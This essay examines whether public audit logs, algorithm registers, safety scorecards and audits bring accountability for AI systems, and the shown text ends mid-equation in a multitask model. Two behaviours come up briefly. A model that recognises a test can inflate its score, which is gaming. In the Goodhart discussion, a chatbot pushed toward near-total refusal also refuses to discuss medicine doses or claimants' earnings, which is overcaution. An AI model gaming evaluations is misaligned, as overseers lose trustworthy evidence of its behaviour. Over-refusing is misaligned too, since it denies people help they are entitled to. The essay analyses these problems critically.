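# Public audit logs and published scores for AI systems: what they measure, what gets gamed and whether they bring accountability

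## What public logs, registers and scorecards are

Public audit logs, algorithm registers and scorecards are ways of publishing information about artificial intelligence (AI) systems so that people outside the organisations that build or run them can judge how the systems behave. Governments publish registers of the algorithms their departments use. Researchers and campaign groups publish scores and rankings of AI models and the companies that make them. Engineers have long kept computer security logs, mostly in private, and some researchers now want AI developers and deployers to keep logs that outsiders can check. Third-party audits are a fourth instrument, but they are usually done in private, and the public sees at most a summary.

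A log records what happened, a register lists which systems are in use, a scorecard rates how good they are, and an audit checks whether a claim about them is true. In public debate, people often call all four "transparency", although an organisation can do one of them well and the rest badly.

### One chatbot, four instruments

In an invented case, a city benefits office puts a chatbot on its website in March 2026 to answer questions about housing support. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more of it, which the office rents from a vendor. The office's web team writes a prompt template, a page of standing instructions that steers the answers. On 2 May a woman who works twenty hours a week asks whether she can claim, and the chatbot wrongly replies that she cannot. She does not apply, and she loses two months of payments before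 a caseworker notices.

An audit log is a time-ordered record of what a system did and of the decisions people made about it, detailed enough for others to reconstruct events. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, has both halves of the idea: the entry *audit log* describes a chronological record of system activities, and the entry *audit trail* requires enough detail to reconstruct a sequence of events from start to result. For language models, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, add the human side. They want approvals, and waivers of the normal checks, in the same record as the technical events, with the person responsible and the reason. With the fields they propose, one entry from the benefits office might look like this:

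| Field | Sample log entry |
| --- | --- |
| Event number | 004417 |
| Time | 14 April 2026, 16:52:08 |
| System and deployment | Benefits chatbot, public website |
| Actor | Duty engineer, web team |
| Event type | Change of live configuration |
| Model version | benefits-chat-3 |
| Details | Replaced prompt template 11 with template 12 to shorten answers; approval: none |
| Previous hash | 9c41…e7 |
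| Current hash | 2ab8…05 |

The last two rows make the log tamper-evident. A hash is a short string calculated from data, and almost any change to the data produces a different string. The program calculates each entry's hash from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If the engineer later edits the April entry to add an approval, an auditor who recalculates the chain will find that the hashes no longer match. A determined insider could also recalculate every later hash, so stronger designs add cryptographic signatures or store a copy of the chain's state with an outside service. These measures don't ensure completeness, which is the separate property that every event was recorded.

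A log entry about the woman's conversation would probably contain little of what she typed. To protect privacy, Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging hashes and redacted summaries that point to fuller records under stricter access. They also accept that a log shows the order of events but not their causes. Here, the log shows that somebody changed the chatbot's instructions without approval eighteen days before the bad advice, which looks damning but may be a coincidence.

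An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithms or AI systems an organisation uses, with a standard description of each. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*, mapped 75 active ones around the world. To count, a register had to be online and give at least minimal details of each system, such as its name, the public body that uses it and its purpose. Many go further. The Canadian federal register, which Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) examined in *Bureaucratic Silences*, also has fields for users, status, data sources, developer and results. On that model the benefits office might publish:

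| Field | Sample register entry |
| --- | --- |
| Name | Housing support assistant |
| Organisation | City benefits office |
| Description | Answers general questions about eligibility and how to apply |
| Primary users | Members of the public |
| Status | In production since March 2026 |
| Developer | Outside vendor; the office's web team writes the instructions |
| Data sources | Published benefit rules |
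| Personal information | Users may type personal details |
| Results | Shorter telephone queues |

The woman could learn from this entry that the chatbot exists and which office to complain to, which is more than many people can find out about the systems that affect them. But a register of this kind doesn't include details such as the change of instructions, so the entry was accurate on both 13 April and 15 April.

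A scorecard is a published grade, score or ranking of AI systems or of the companies that make them. Suppose that in early April a consultant wrote 200 questions about the benefit rules, put them to the chatbot and compared the replies with an answer key:

| Part of the score | Sample score |
| --- | --- |
| Phenomenon | Reliability of benefits advice |
| Task | Answering 200 written questions about the rules |
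| Metric | Share of answers that match the key |
| Result | 184 of 200, or 92% |
| Published claim | "Grade A: safe and reliable advice" |

Apart from the result, the rows follow Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. A benchmark is a standard test. They treat it as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon, and the test's makers then make a claim about that phenomenon. The 92% is a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in for a quality nobody can measure directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is named after or, as Bean and colleagues put it, the degree to which the score is evidence for the claim.

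The mistake is usually in concluding "safe and reliable" from "92%". If 20 of the 200 questions were about part-time work, the woman's topic, and all 16 errors were among them, the chatbot answered only one in five of those questions correctly, though it was right on every other topic. The grade would then be useless to her, even though the consultant's arithmetic is correct.

A third-party audit is an examination by a body independent of both the developer and the deployer, often with access to information that the public does not have. An auditor could read the restricted conversation records and rerun the consultant's test. Suppose she finds that the 92% score came from template 11 and that the live chatbot, which uses template 12, scores 81%. The office has then been advertising a score that its live system never achieved. She also finds that the chatbot failed the part-time questions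 under both templates, so the unapproved change, though a breach of procedure, did not cause the woman's loss.

Ojewale and colleagues note that external auditors have typically had a limited view of internal processes and logs. Without the log, this auditor might never have learned that there were two templates. Her findings may still not reach the public, since a register does not necessarily include them. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena list the publication of audit results as a separate transparency instrument.

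### Scoring "alignment" and "ethics"

Many published scores concern qualities that, unlike benefits advice, have no right answers. This is true above all of "alignment", which loosely means how far an AI system behaves as its designers, its users or society at large want. These groups can want different things, so anyone who scores alignment has already chosen whose wishes to use as the standard.

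Social scientists call a quality of this sort a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with a person's height, which anyone can measure directly. Researchers check a test of a construct by comparing its scores with scores from other tests. Two tests of honesty should rank models in much the same order, and their scores should be more closely related to each other than to scores for, say, mathematical skill.

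Such checks assume some agreement on what the construct is. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmark papers they reviewed defined the phenomenon under test, but that nearly half of those definitions were contested. They single out alignment benchmarks as a category where contested definitions are common, and give "harmlessness" as an example. Two scorers could both publish a figure for harmlessness while defining it differently. One definition would give the benefits chatbot a perfect score if it refused every question about earnings, while another would count those refusals as harm, since people would go without money the law entitles them to.

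A common way to test "ethical performance" is to give a model moral dilemmas and grade what it writes. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) objects to the usual inference that a model that writes about ethical dilemmas is engaging in moral reasoning. The text may reflect only regularities in language, and the paper calls traits that researchers read into such regularities "measurement phantoms". A scorer can avoid the question of inner reasoning by claiming only that the model behaves well, but that claim needs evidence from situations like those the model will actually meet, since an excellent essay on fairness to the poor is weak evidence of what a chatbot will tell a part-time worker.

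It also matters what sort of thing is getting the grade. Published scores attach to at least three:

- **A model's behaviour in tests.** The vendor's model might refuse 99% of dangerous requests in a laboratory.
- **A company's practices.** The vendor might earn a high grade for publishing a safety policy, protecting whistleblowers and paying for outside testing.
- **The effects of a deployed system.** Claimants might receive more or less of the money due to them after the chatbot arrives.

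All three could go on a scorecard under the heading "responsible AI", but a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. For example, a company can be careful and still sell a model that an office then misconfigures. Jakob Mökander and colleagues, whose work Ojewale and colleagues draw on, make a similar division between audits of governance, of models and of applications. Test scores are the easiest of the three to produce. Effects are the hardest to measure, because somebody has to find out what happened to people. Tests are also rarely realistic. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

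### Accountability as a relation

People who call for publication usually want accountability, and the two are easy to confuse. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, and much later writing has adopted his definition. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a professional body or a journalist.

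The definition is narrow because Bovens thought "accountability" had become a dustbin for good intentions, and he wanted a version that would let a researcher establish whether a given official was subject to it. Transparency alone does not meet the definition, because it can give a forum the information it needs but does not require any forum to look. Explaining oneself to the general public does not meet it either, because the public at large cannot cross-examine anyone. Bovens also requires that consequences be possible, though they can be informal and nobody has to impose them. Having to explain oneself in front of television cameras can be enough. The forum itself may lack the power to punish. For example, an ombudsman who exposes mismanagement usually relies on parliament to act on it.

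The benefits office's log, register entry and grade all belong to the first step, in which the actor supplies information. If the office publishes all three but nobody has the standing to demand an answer, it is transparent without being accountable. Das and colleagues warn of this when they write that registers risk "offering visibility without contestability". The same log entry could lead to accountability if the city's ombudsman asked why an engineer had changed the instructions without approval, found the explanation poor and reported to the council, which can withhold next year's contract.

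Bovens also describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to what a large organisation does that outsiders cannot tell whom to hold to account. With the chatbot, the vendor trained the model, an engineer changed the template, a manager signed off the launch and a consultant wrote the test. This problem is the best argument for naming an actor in every log entry. A single grade for the chatbot does not show who did what.

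Publication alone may still change behaviour. Bovens doubted that the growing practice of putting inspections and benchmarks on the internet amounted to full accountability, because the means to judge and sanction were often missing. He gave the example of school inspection in the Netherlands and Britain. There was little evidence that the detailed reports led many parents to move their children or complain, yet head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. People who expect scrutiny may adjust before it arrives. Whether AI companies respond the same way, and whether they then improve their conduct or only their published figures, are empirical questions.

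### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Concern about such figures is older than AI. Goodhart's law, in its original form, holds that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in a paper on UK monetary management, which a Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography lists among those from a conference in Sydney in July 1975. He was writing about monetary targeting, the attempt to steer an economy by controlling the quantity of money. Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups* reports that he later called the line a throwaway remark. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

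Most people now quote a broader wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*, from the open-scholarship group FORRT, traces it to *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about the national scrutiny of British universities.

Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more it will attract corruption and distort the process it was meant to monitor. The American psychologist Donald Campbell stated it in the 1970s while writing about the evaluation of social programmes. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that Campbell arguably stated the idea before Goodhart. They describe both laws as cases where a regulator cares about a goal but can act only on a proxy, and pressure on the proxy breaks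 the statistical link between the two. They distinguish several ways this happens.

If the benefits office ties the vendor's fee to the 200-question test, the vendor can train the chatbot on those questions. The score can then climb to 99% while claimants get the same advice as before. Under Campbell's law, the advice may even get worse, because the vendor's staff now spend their time on the test. Logs can be gamed too. An office that expects trouble over unapproved changes can stop logging them, just as police departments judged by the share of crimes they solve can raise that share by recording fewer complaints.

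### Where the disagreement lies

Views on these instruments fall into four groups. Advocates of published scores argue that comparable grades let customers, journalists and regulators put effective pressure on companies. Critics of scores argue that companies learn to respond to this pressure by raising their scores without changing their conduct. Advocates of verifiable logs want organisations to publish tamper-evident records of events and let outsiders draw their own conclusions. Advocates of confidential audits want independent examiners to inspect what companies and agencies will not put online, and to publish the findings.

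The positions differ first on whether the scores are valid, since a score that does not measure safety cannot reward it, and then on how easily a developer, or a model that recognises a test, can raise a score without behaving better. They also differ on how well existing registers have worked, and whether anyone has used an entry to question an agency and get a result. Finally, they differ on whether some metrics and checks resist gaming well enough to stay reliable once published.

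## The case for publishing scores

Advocates of published scores start by pointing out that few people outside the industry have time to read the safety policies, research papers and long technical reports that the leading AI companies publish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares nine companies, has more than ninety pages of appendices, which only condense what its staff collected. A manager at the city benefits office choosing between two vendors won't read any of this, but she might look at a table that gives one vendor a C and the other a D+.

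A grade also lets different people act on the same information. A buyer can ask a low-graded vendor to explain itself, or go elsewhere. An engineer with two job offers can compare the employers' grades. A journalist can report that a company fell from fourth place to seventh, and a legislator can point to a subject on which every company did badly. Companies that care how any of these people respond then have a reason to compete on safety as well as on price and capability. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, worries that competition "may reward profits over safety" and wants visible, comparable grades to create reputational pressure toward safety.

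Advocates can argue that even an inexact grade is better than what the manager would otherwise rely on, which is mostly the vendors' own publicity. They can also point out that a rater needs no new law and can publish within months.

### What has to go right

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) offers the fullest theory of when disclosure works. It examines eighteen policies that made organisations publish facts about themselves, on matters such as restaurant hygiene, car rollovers and company accounts. Fung, Graham and Weil call such policies "targeted transparency" because a government requires specific facts for a specific purpose, such as reducing injuries. They began as sceptics and came to think that some of the policies clearly worked and others were costly failures. The successful policies gave people facts they wanted, at a time and in a form that suited decisions they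 were already making.

Fung and his co-authors describe an "action cycle" that runs from the organisation to the public and back. Broken into steps, it requires that:

1. the company discloses information that is accurate and comparable with its rivals' information;
2. people who deal with the company see the information and understand it;
3. they care about it and have a real choice to make;
4. they choose differently because of it;
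5. the company notices, and connects the change with what it disclosed;
6. the company responds by improving the thing the policy was meant to improve.

Fung and colleagues say that a policy has *effects* if it changes people's behaviour, but is *effective* only if those changes significantly advance its aim. Nutrition labels, for example, have sometimes led dieters to buy food that was low in fat but high in calories.

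Steps 2 to 4 depend on how easily people can use the information in everyday life. A hygiene grade has little value in a town with one restaurant. Home buyers are unlikely to read technical reports on pollution, however much they care about it. American employers must post safety sheets for the hazardous chemicals they use, but one study found that workers could understand only about 60% of the contents, and many who did understand were daunted by the prospect of changing jobs or arguing with their managers. The AI companies' technical reports resemble those safety sheets, which is a good reason to add a letter grade to each report.

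*Full Disclosure* also sets out the drawbacks of a letter grade. The grade loses detail and replaces the reader's judgement of what matters with the rater's. According to the book, a rating is unlikely to work if people don't trust the rater, and it counts as transparency only if readers can get at the underlying facts.

Another difficulty is that private groups run both of the AI indexes described below. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) points out that only a government can compel disclosure. A private rater has to work with whatever companies choose to reveal, so step 1 depends partly on the goodwill of the companies being graded.

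### The restaurants of Los Angeles

The best-known evidence that the whole cycle can work comes from restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. The county had inspected restaurants for years, but two months after the broadcast an ordinance began requiring them to display their latest result on a card in the window. As the Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Restaurant Hygiene to Protect Public Health* explains, an inspector starts from 100 and deducts points for each violation. A score of 90 or more earns an A, the 80s a B and the 70s a C.

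Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), studied hygiene grade cards using inspection results and tax records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. They found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue had no relation to changes in its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A grade brought in 5% more revenue on average than a B.

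Jin and Leslie recognized that inspectors might have become more generous, so they looked at hospital admissions, which inspectors do not control. They concluded that hygiene grade cards had cut admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. They also argued that some kitchens must have become cleaner, because customers switching to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole fall. A later analysis, *Impact of restaurant hygiene grade cards on foodborne-disease hospitalizations*, estimated the fall at 13.1%.

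These results were influential. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, count nearly thirty jurisdictions that have since adopted restaurant grades. They found that people cited the illness result in 61% of the adoption debates they identified. They also describe Los Angeles as the model case for *Full Disclosure*. But when they rebuilt the hospital analysis with more data, the illness result did not hold up.

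The core of the original calculation is a difference between two differences:

effect = (Los Angeles after − Los Angeles before) − (rest of California after − rest of California before)

The subtraction isolates the effect of the cards only if illness would otherwise have followed the same trend in both places. Jin and Leslie's hospital data covered 1995 to 1999. Ho and his co-authors extended the data to cover 1983 to 2009 and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California just before the original data began. Admissions in Los Angeles peaked in 1994 and were already falling when the cards were introduced. Northern California, part of the comparison group, had escaped the outbreak, so admissions there had no similar peak to fall from.

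Ho and colleagues then ran the original calculation on the other counties of Southern California, none of which had changed its grading policy, and found the same apparent effect. Jin and Leslie had used other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers, as a second comparison. Ho and colleagues found that the model wrongly assumed these and foodborne illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. When they removed that assumption and used Southern California as the comparison, the benefit disappeared.

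According to Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Jin and Leslie's reply accepts that results without the faulty assumption are more trustworthy, and that illness fell in much the same way across the region. Jin and Leslie suggest that the Los Angeles cards may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho think this very unlikely, because the drop in illness was as large in the other counties as in Los Angeles and appeared within the first three months of 1998, before inspectors could have visited all of Los Angeles County's more than 20,000 restaurants. They credit reforms in egg production, since a single large egg ranch seems to have been the main source of the outbreak.

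This does not prove that the cards failed to prevent illness. Ho and colleagues warn in an earlier version of their paper that sounder designs lack the statistical power to detect even a substantial effect. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, and they offer no reason to doubt them. Los Angeles is therefore still good evidence for the first five steps of the cycle: people read the cards, revenue shifted and restaurants got higher scores. The evidence for the sixth step is now weak, because without the hospital data it is hard to tell whether kitchens got cleaner or inspectors became more lenient. The Transparency Policy Project reports that the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% to 83% by 2003, but also reports some evidence of growing leniency among inspectors.

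### How the AI Safety Index arrives at a grade

Some published scores, such as the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, rate how models behave, while the AI Safety Index rates companies. For its fourth edition, in July 2026, the institute chose nine companies, mainly from a public ranking of model capability, and made sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia.

Its staff then compiled evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators include whether independent experts test a model before its release and whether the company publishes its whistleblowing policy. The evidence came from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports up to 3 June 2026. The staff also sent each company a 35-question survey about practices that rarely become public. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek,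 Mistral and xAI did not.

Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence. Each gave every company a letter for each domain within the reviewer's expertise, and decided how much the various indicators in that domain should count. The institute converted the letters into American grade points, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains with equal weight. The top three companies came out as follows, with the grade points for each letter in brackets:

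| Domain (number of indicators) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk Assessment (6) | C+ (2.3) | C+ (2.3) | C+ (2.3) |
| Current Harms (9) | B− (2.7) | C (2.0) | C (2.0) |
| Safety Frameworks (4) | B− (2.7) | C+ (2.3) | C (2.0) |
| Existential Safety (4) | D+ (1.3) | D+ (1.3) | D (1.0) |
| Governance and Accountability (4) | B (3.0) | C (2.0) | C− (1.7) |
| Information Sharing (10) | B+ (3.3) | B− (2.7) | B− (2.7) |
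| Average of the letters above | 2.55 | 2.10 | 1.95 |
| Published overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |
| Published overall grade | C+ | C | C |

Meta followed with 1.32, then Z.ai (0.88), Alibaba Cloud (0.87), xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33).

Anthropic's six domain letters average 2.55 points, but its published score is 2.66. The likely explanation is rounding. The institute seems to round scores down to the next letter. Anthropic's 2.66 became a C+ (2.3), although it is much closer to a B− (2.7), and OpenAI's 2.28 became a C, although it is nearly a C+. If the institute also rounds down domain scores, the letters will understate them, which would explain why all nine companies' letters average less than their published scores.

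eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported the result to an audience of business buyers. If the institute had rounded to the nearest letter grade, Anthropic would have had a B− and the headline would have been false. The full report also gives OpenAI two different grades, a C+ in one sentence and a C in the table.

Equal weighting of the domains is another choice. It makes an indicator of existential safety count, on average, two and a half times as much as an indicator of information sharing, because the first domain has four indicators and the second has ten. The choice of weights makes little difference at the top of the table. Google DeepMind has a higher letter grade than each of the six companies below it in every domain, so no set of weights could push it out of the top three. Anthropic's letter grades are at least as high as OpenAI's in every domain.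 The institute reports that OpenAI is ahead on risk assessment, where both have a C+, but if the other five domains had equal weight, OpenAI would take first place only if risk assessment made up more than half of the total.

The lower rankings are less reliable. Only a hundredth of a point separates Z.ai from Alibaba Cloud, and both would overtake Meta if current harms counted for half the total score. A buyer can reasonably rely on the gap between the top three and the rest, at least as a summary of the panel's opinion, but finishing fifth instead of sixth is not a good reason to choose a vendor.

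Some critics distrust the panel. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The institute lists that statement among its own projects. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights (the numbers that make a model work) so that others can adapt and secure the models.

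Readers can address the first of these complaints themselves because the institute publishes the domain grades. If someone who rejects the institute's views on existential risk leaves that domain out, the top four companies keep their order and Anthropic's average rises to a B−. But the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the seven reviewers disagreed. It also says that it cannot verify what companies tell it and must assume that their official reports are truthful. A private rater can't easily avoid this, but it means that step 1 of the cycle depends on trusting the companies.

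### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index counts disclosures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has a narrower scope. It measures how much a company tells the public about its main foundation model, a large, general-purpose model that others can build products on. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities run the index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes its third and latest edition.

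The researchers write 100 indicators, each with notes on what a company must disclose to satisfy it. The indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; the model itself, including its risks; and its use and its effects on society. The researchers then choose companies and ask each for a report. If a company declines, they may search for the information themselves. They award points, discuss the results with the company and publish a total out of 100.

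Scoring what companies disclose requires less judgement than the safety index, since people can more easily agree on whether a company has stated its energy use than on whether its safety plan is credible. It also measures less, because a company could earn the points by fully describing a reckless practice.

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Where the information came from | Average score | Top score |
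| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | Public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Original 100 | Companies' reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Revised 100 | Reports from seven companies; researchers' searches for six | 40 | 95 |

The averages for the three years are not directly comparable, because the scoring changed before both the sharp rise in 2024 and the almost complete reversal in 2025. In 2023 the researchers counted only information that was already public, but in 2024 companies could also earn points for facts they first disclosed in their reports to the index. In 2025 the researchers changed the indicators for the first time and deliberately made several harder to satisfy.

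The set of companies changed too. Four of the thirteen were new in 2025, and they scored badly. DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and Midjourney and xAI 14 each. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49 instead of 40.69, and the fall since 2024 would have been roughly nine points instead of seventeen. The tougher indicators account for some unknown part of those nine points.

But some companies did become more secretive. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, released no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google released its Gemini 2.5 documents late. AI21 Labs disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024, but not in 2025. Changes to the index's indicators cannot explain these cases. IBM, by contrast, scored 95, the highest in the index's history. The project's website, Stanford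 CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), still lists the December 2025 edition as the current one.

### Have the scores moved companies?

The 2024 edition of the transparency index is the best evidence that published scores can change what companies disclose. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that each company disclosed, on average, information on 16.6 indicators that it had not made public before. The link to the index is unusually direct because companies released the information in reports they wrote for it. Wan and colleagues add that some companies set up internal procedures for this reporting. They also report that the 2023 edition informed the EU AI Act's transparency rules for general-purpose models and a bill in the US Congress, the kind of influence on legislators that advocates hope for.

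The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the researchers approached them fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% (seven of 23) in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral both wrote their own reports in 2024 but left the researchers to write them in 2025.

The 2025 scores fit the theory fairly well. The three most transparent companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, whose purchasing staff presumably ask for documentation and can buy elsewhere. Five of the largest developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these firms want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. If so, publishing scores may keep large companies with reputations to protect from scoring very low, though it did not do so for xAI, which scored 14 out of 100.

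Evidence from the safety index is thinner. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's press release of December 2025, announced that five leading companies had taken part in its survey "for the first time". This probably means that the number had reached five for the first time, not that all five were new. According to the 2026 report, xAI failed to answer for the first time since the first edition, so it must have answered in 2025 and earlier. The number of participants was again five in 2026, but out of nine companies rather than eight, and xAI was no longer among them.

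Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies, and that the response shows they care. He is in a position to hear about such discussions and may be right, but he is judging his own project. Answering the survey is also one of the 37 indicators, so a company can improve its grade a little just by returning the form. The institute also publishes a list of changes that would raise each company's score "with relatively modest effort". Cases in which a company made one of those changes and said why would be much stronger evidence of impact than a response rate.

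The same July 2026 report contains the most serious evidence against the idea that scores improve conduct. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four highest-ranked companies, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. Some of the new versions allow a company to relax its precautions if competitors do not take similar ones. Companies were thus citing competition, which advocates of scores expect to raise standards, as a reason to lower them.

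A ranking does little to discourage rivals from retreating together, because none of them loses its place. Letter grades should discourage this more, since the reviewers grade against fixed standards. OpenAI slipped from a C+ to a C, and of the eight companies that were also in the previous edition, four got a lower grade and one got a higher grade, although the institute had added two indicators since then. Yet Anthropic kept its C+ and its first place, even though one reviewer wrote that its retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

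Defenders of the index can answer that it brought the retreat to public attention, and Axios did make the retreat its headline. They can also argue that companies might have retreated further without the grades, which is possible but hard to test. AI has no counterpart to the Los Angeles tax records, which showed customers responding to restaurant grades, so it is unclear whether buyers or job-seekers act on a company's C or D. Ho and his co-authors could also check the restaurant results against nearby counties without the new cards, but the safety index grades most of the leading AI developers, leaving few comparable ungraded companies.

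## The case that published scores distort behaviour

Critics of published scores mostly expect companies to respond to them, but worry that the effort will be taken from work that nobody grades. A safety team has a limited number of engineers and a few weeks before each launch. A company that wants to move from a C to a B will assign those engineers to whatever the rater counts and postpone other work, such as a study of what claimants do after reading a benefits chatbot's answers.

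Scores can distort behaviour without anyone being dishonest, and critics argue that publishing them makes the distortion worse. Engineers who keep a score to themselves can use it to find faults, and they gain little by inflating it. Once customers, journalists and investors see the score, sales and reputations depend on it. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) makes this complaint about AI and argues that current business practices and the online environment aggravate the harm.

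Health care offers some support for the point about publicity. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) cites two studies in which hospitals and surgeons became choosier about their patients when report cards were public. The same studies found that care also improved under public reporting. If public reporting caused both effects, the case against it depends on which effect is larger.

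### Four ways a score comes apart from safety

Manheim and Garrabrant start with a regulator who accepts any system that scores above some threshold. They distinguish four ways the score can then stop reflecting the goal, here safety. Several of these often happen together.

In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus random error, so anyone who selects for high scores also selects for lucky errors. Suppose that chatbots answer 80% of benefits questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that luck in the choice of test questions adds an error with the same standard deviation. If both follow a bell curve, then on average half of a chatbot's lead over the mean score is luck. A chatbot that scores 92% has an expected true rate of 86%, though the top scorer is still the best bet. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents,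 suggests that this is the easiest form to correct for, since a buyer who knows how noisy the test is can discount the score.

*Extremal* Goodhart happens when selection pushes a measure beyond the range in which anyone checked it. Among chatbots that refuse between 60% and 90% of dangerous requests, the ones that refuse more may well be safer. A developer who pushes the rate to 99.9% may produce a chatbot that also refuses to discuss medicine doses or a claimant's earnings. In this case the rater treated a curved relationship as linear. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe cases where the relationship itself changes past some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* considers extremal failures harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

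*Causal* Goodhart comes from a regulator's own intervention. Suppose that companies with large safety teams tend to publish detailed safety frameworks. A government notices that developers with frameworks tend to be safer, and orders every developer to publish one. Developers without a safety team hire a consultant to write theirs. The order doesn't make anyone less safe, but a framework is now only weak evidence that a developer has a safety team. An intervention can also weaken a measure while doing some good. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking generally. Marks on two different tests may rise, but the two sets of marks correlate less than before, because pupils now differ less in a skill that used to help the same pupils do well on both.

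The last variant, *adversarial* Goodhart, involves someone with different goals who knows how the measure works. A vendor that wants to sell its cheapest models can make twenty versions and look for cheap ones that happen to do well on an index's tests. Buyers who choose by score will then unknowingly choose the vendor's cheap models. Rewards can also produce what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. If an index gave points for each safety flaw a company found and fixed, a developer could release products earlier, with more flaws, and later collect points for fixing them.

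*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an early version of this scheme, objects that regressional error does not seem to be what the original law was about and that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful. Regressional error in a published score would mislead buyers even if every company ignored its grade, so it is not evidence that scores distort behaviour. Most of the critics' case rests on the adversarial variant, which covers everything from a vendor that reassigns some engineers to one that cheats. Economists have a more exact account of why a vendor would reassign its engineers.

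### The multitask model

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure part of the work and reward it. One example was the American dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right even if the tests were accurate and the teachers honest, because rewarding one task also draws attention away from the others.

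A cut-down version of their model, with an AI developer in place of the teacher, needs five symbols:

- m is the developer's effort on safety work that the scorecard measures;
- u is its effort on safety work that the scorecard does not measure;
- w is the reward, in sales or reputation, that a better score brings for each unit of m;
- b is the motive the developer already had for both kinds of work, such as conscience or fear of lawsuits;
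- k, usually between 0 and 1, is how far the two kinds of work compete for the same people and time.

The developer chooses m and u to make this sum as large as possible:

(w + b)m + bu − ½(m² + u²) − kmu

The first two terms are the developer's gains. The squared terms make each extra unit of effort more costly than the one before, and the final term makes each kind of work more costly the more the developer does of the other. At the best choice, one more sliver of either kind of effort would bring in exactly what it cost, which gives two equations:

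w + b = m + ku

b = u + km

Solving them for the two efforts gives:

m = b/(1 + k) + w/(1 − k²)

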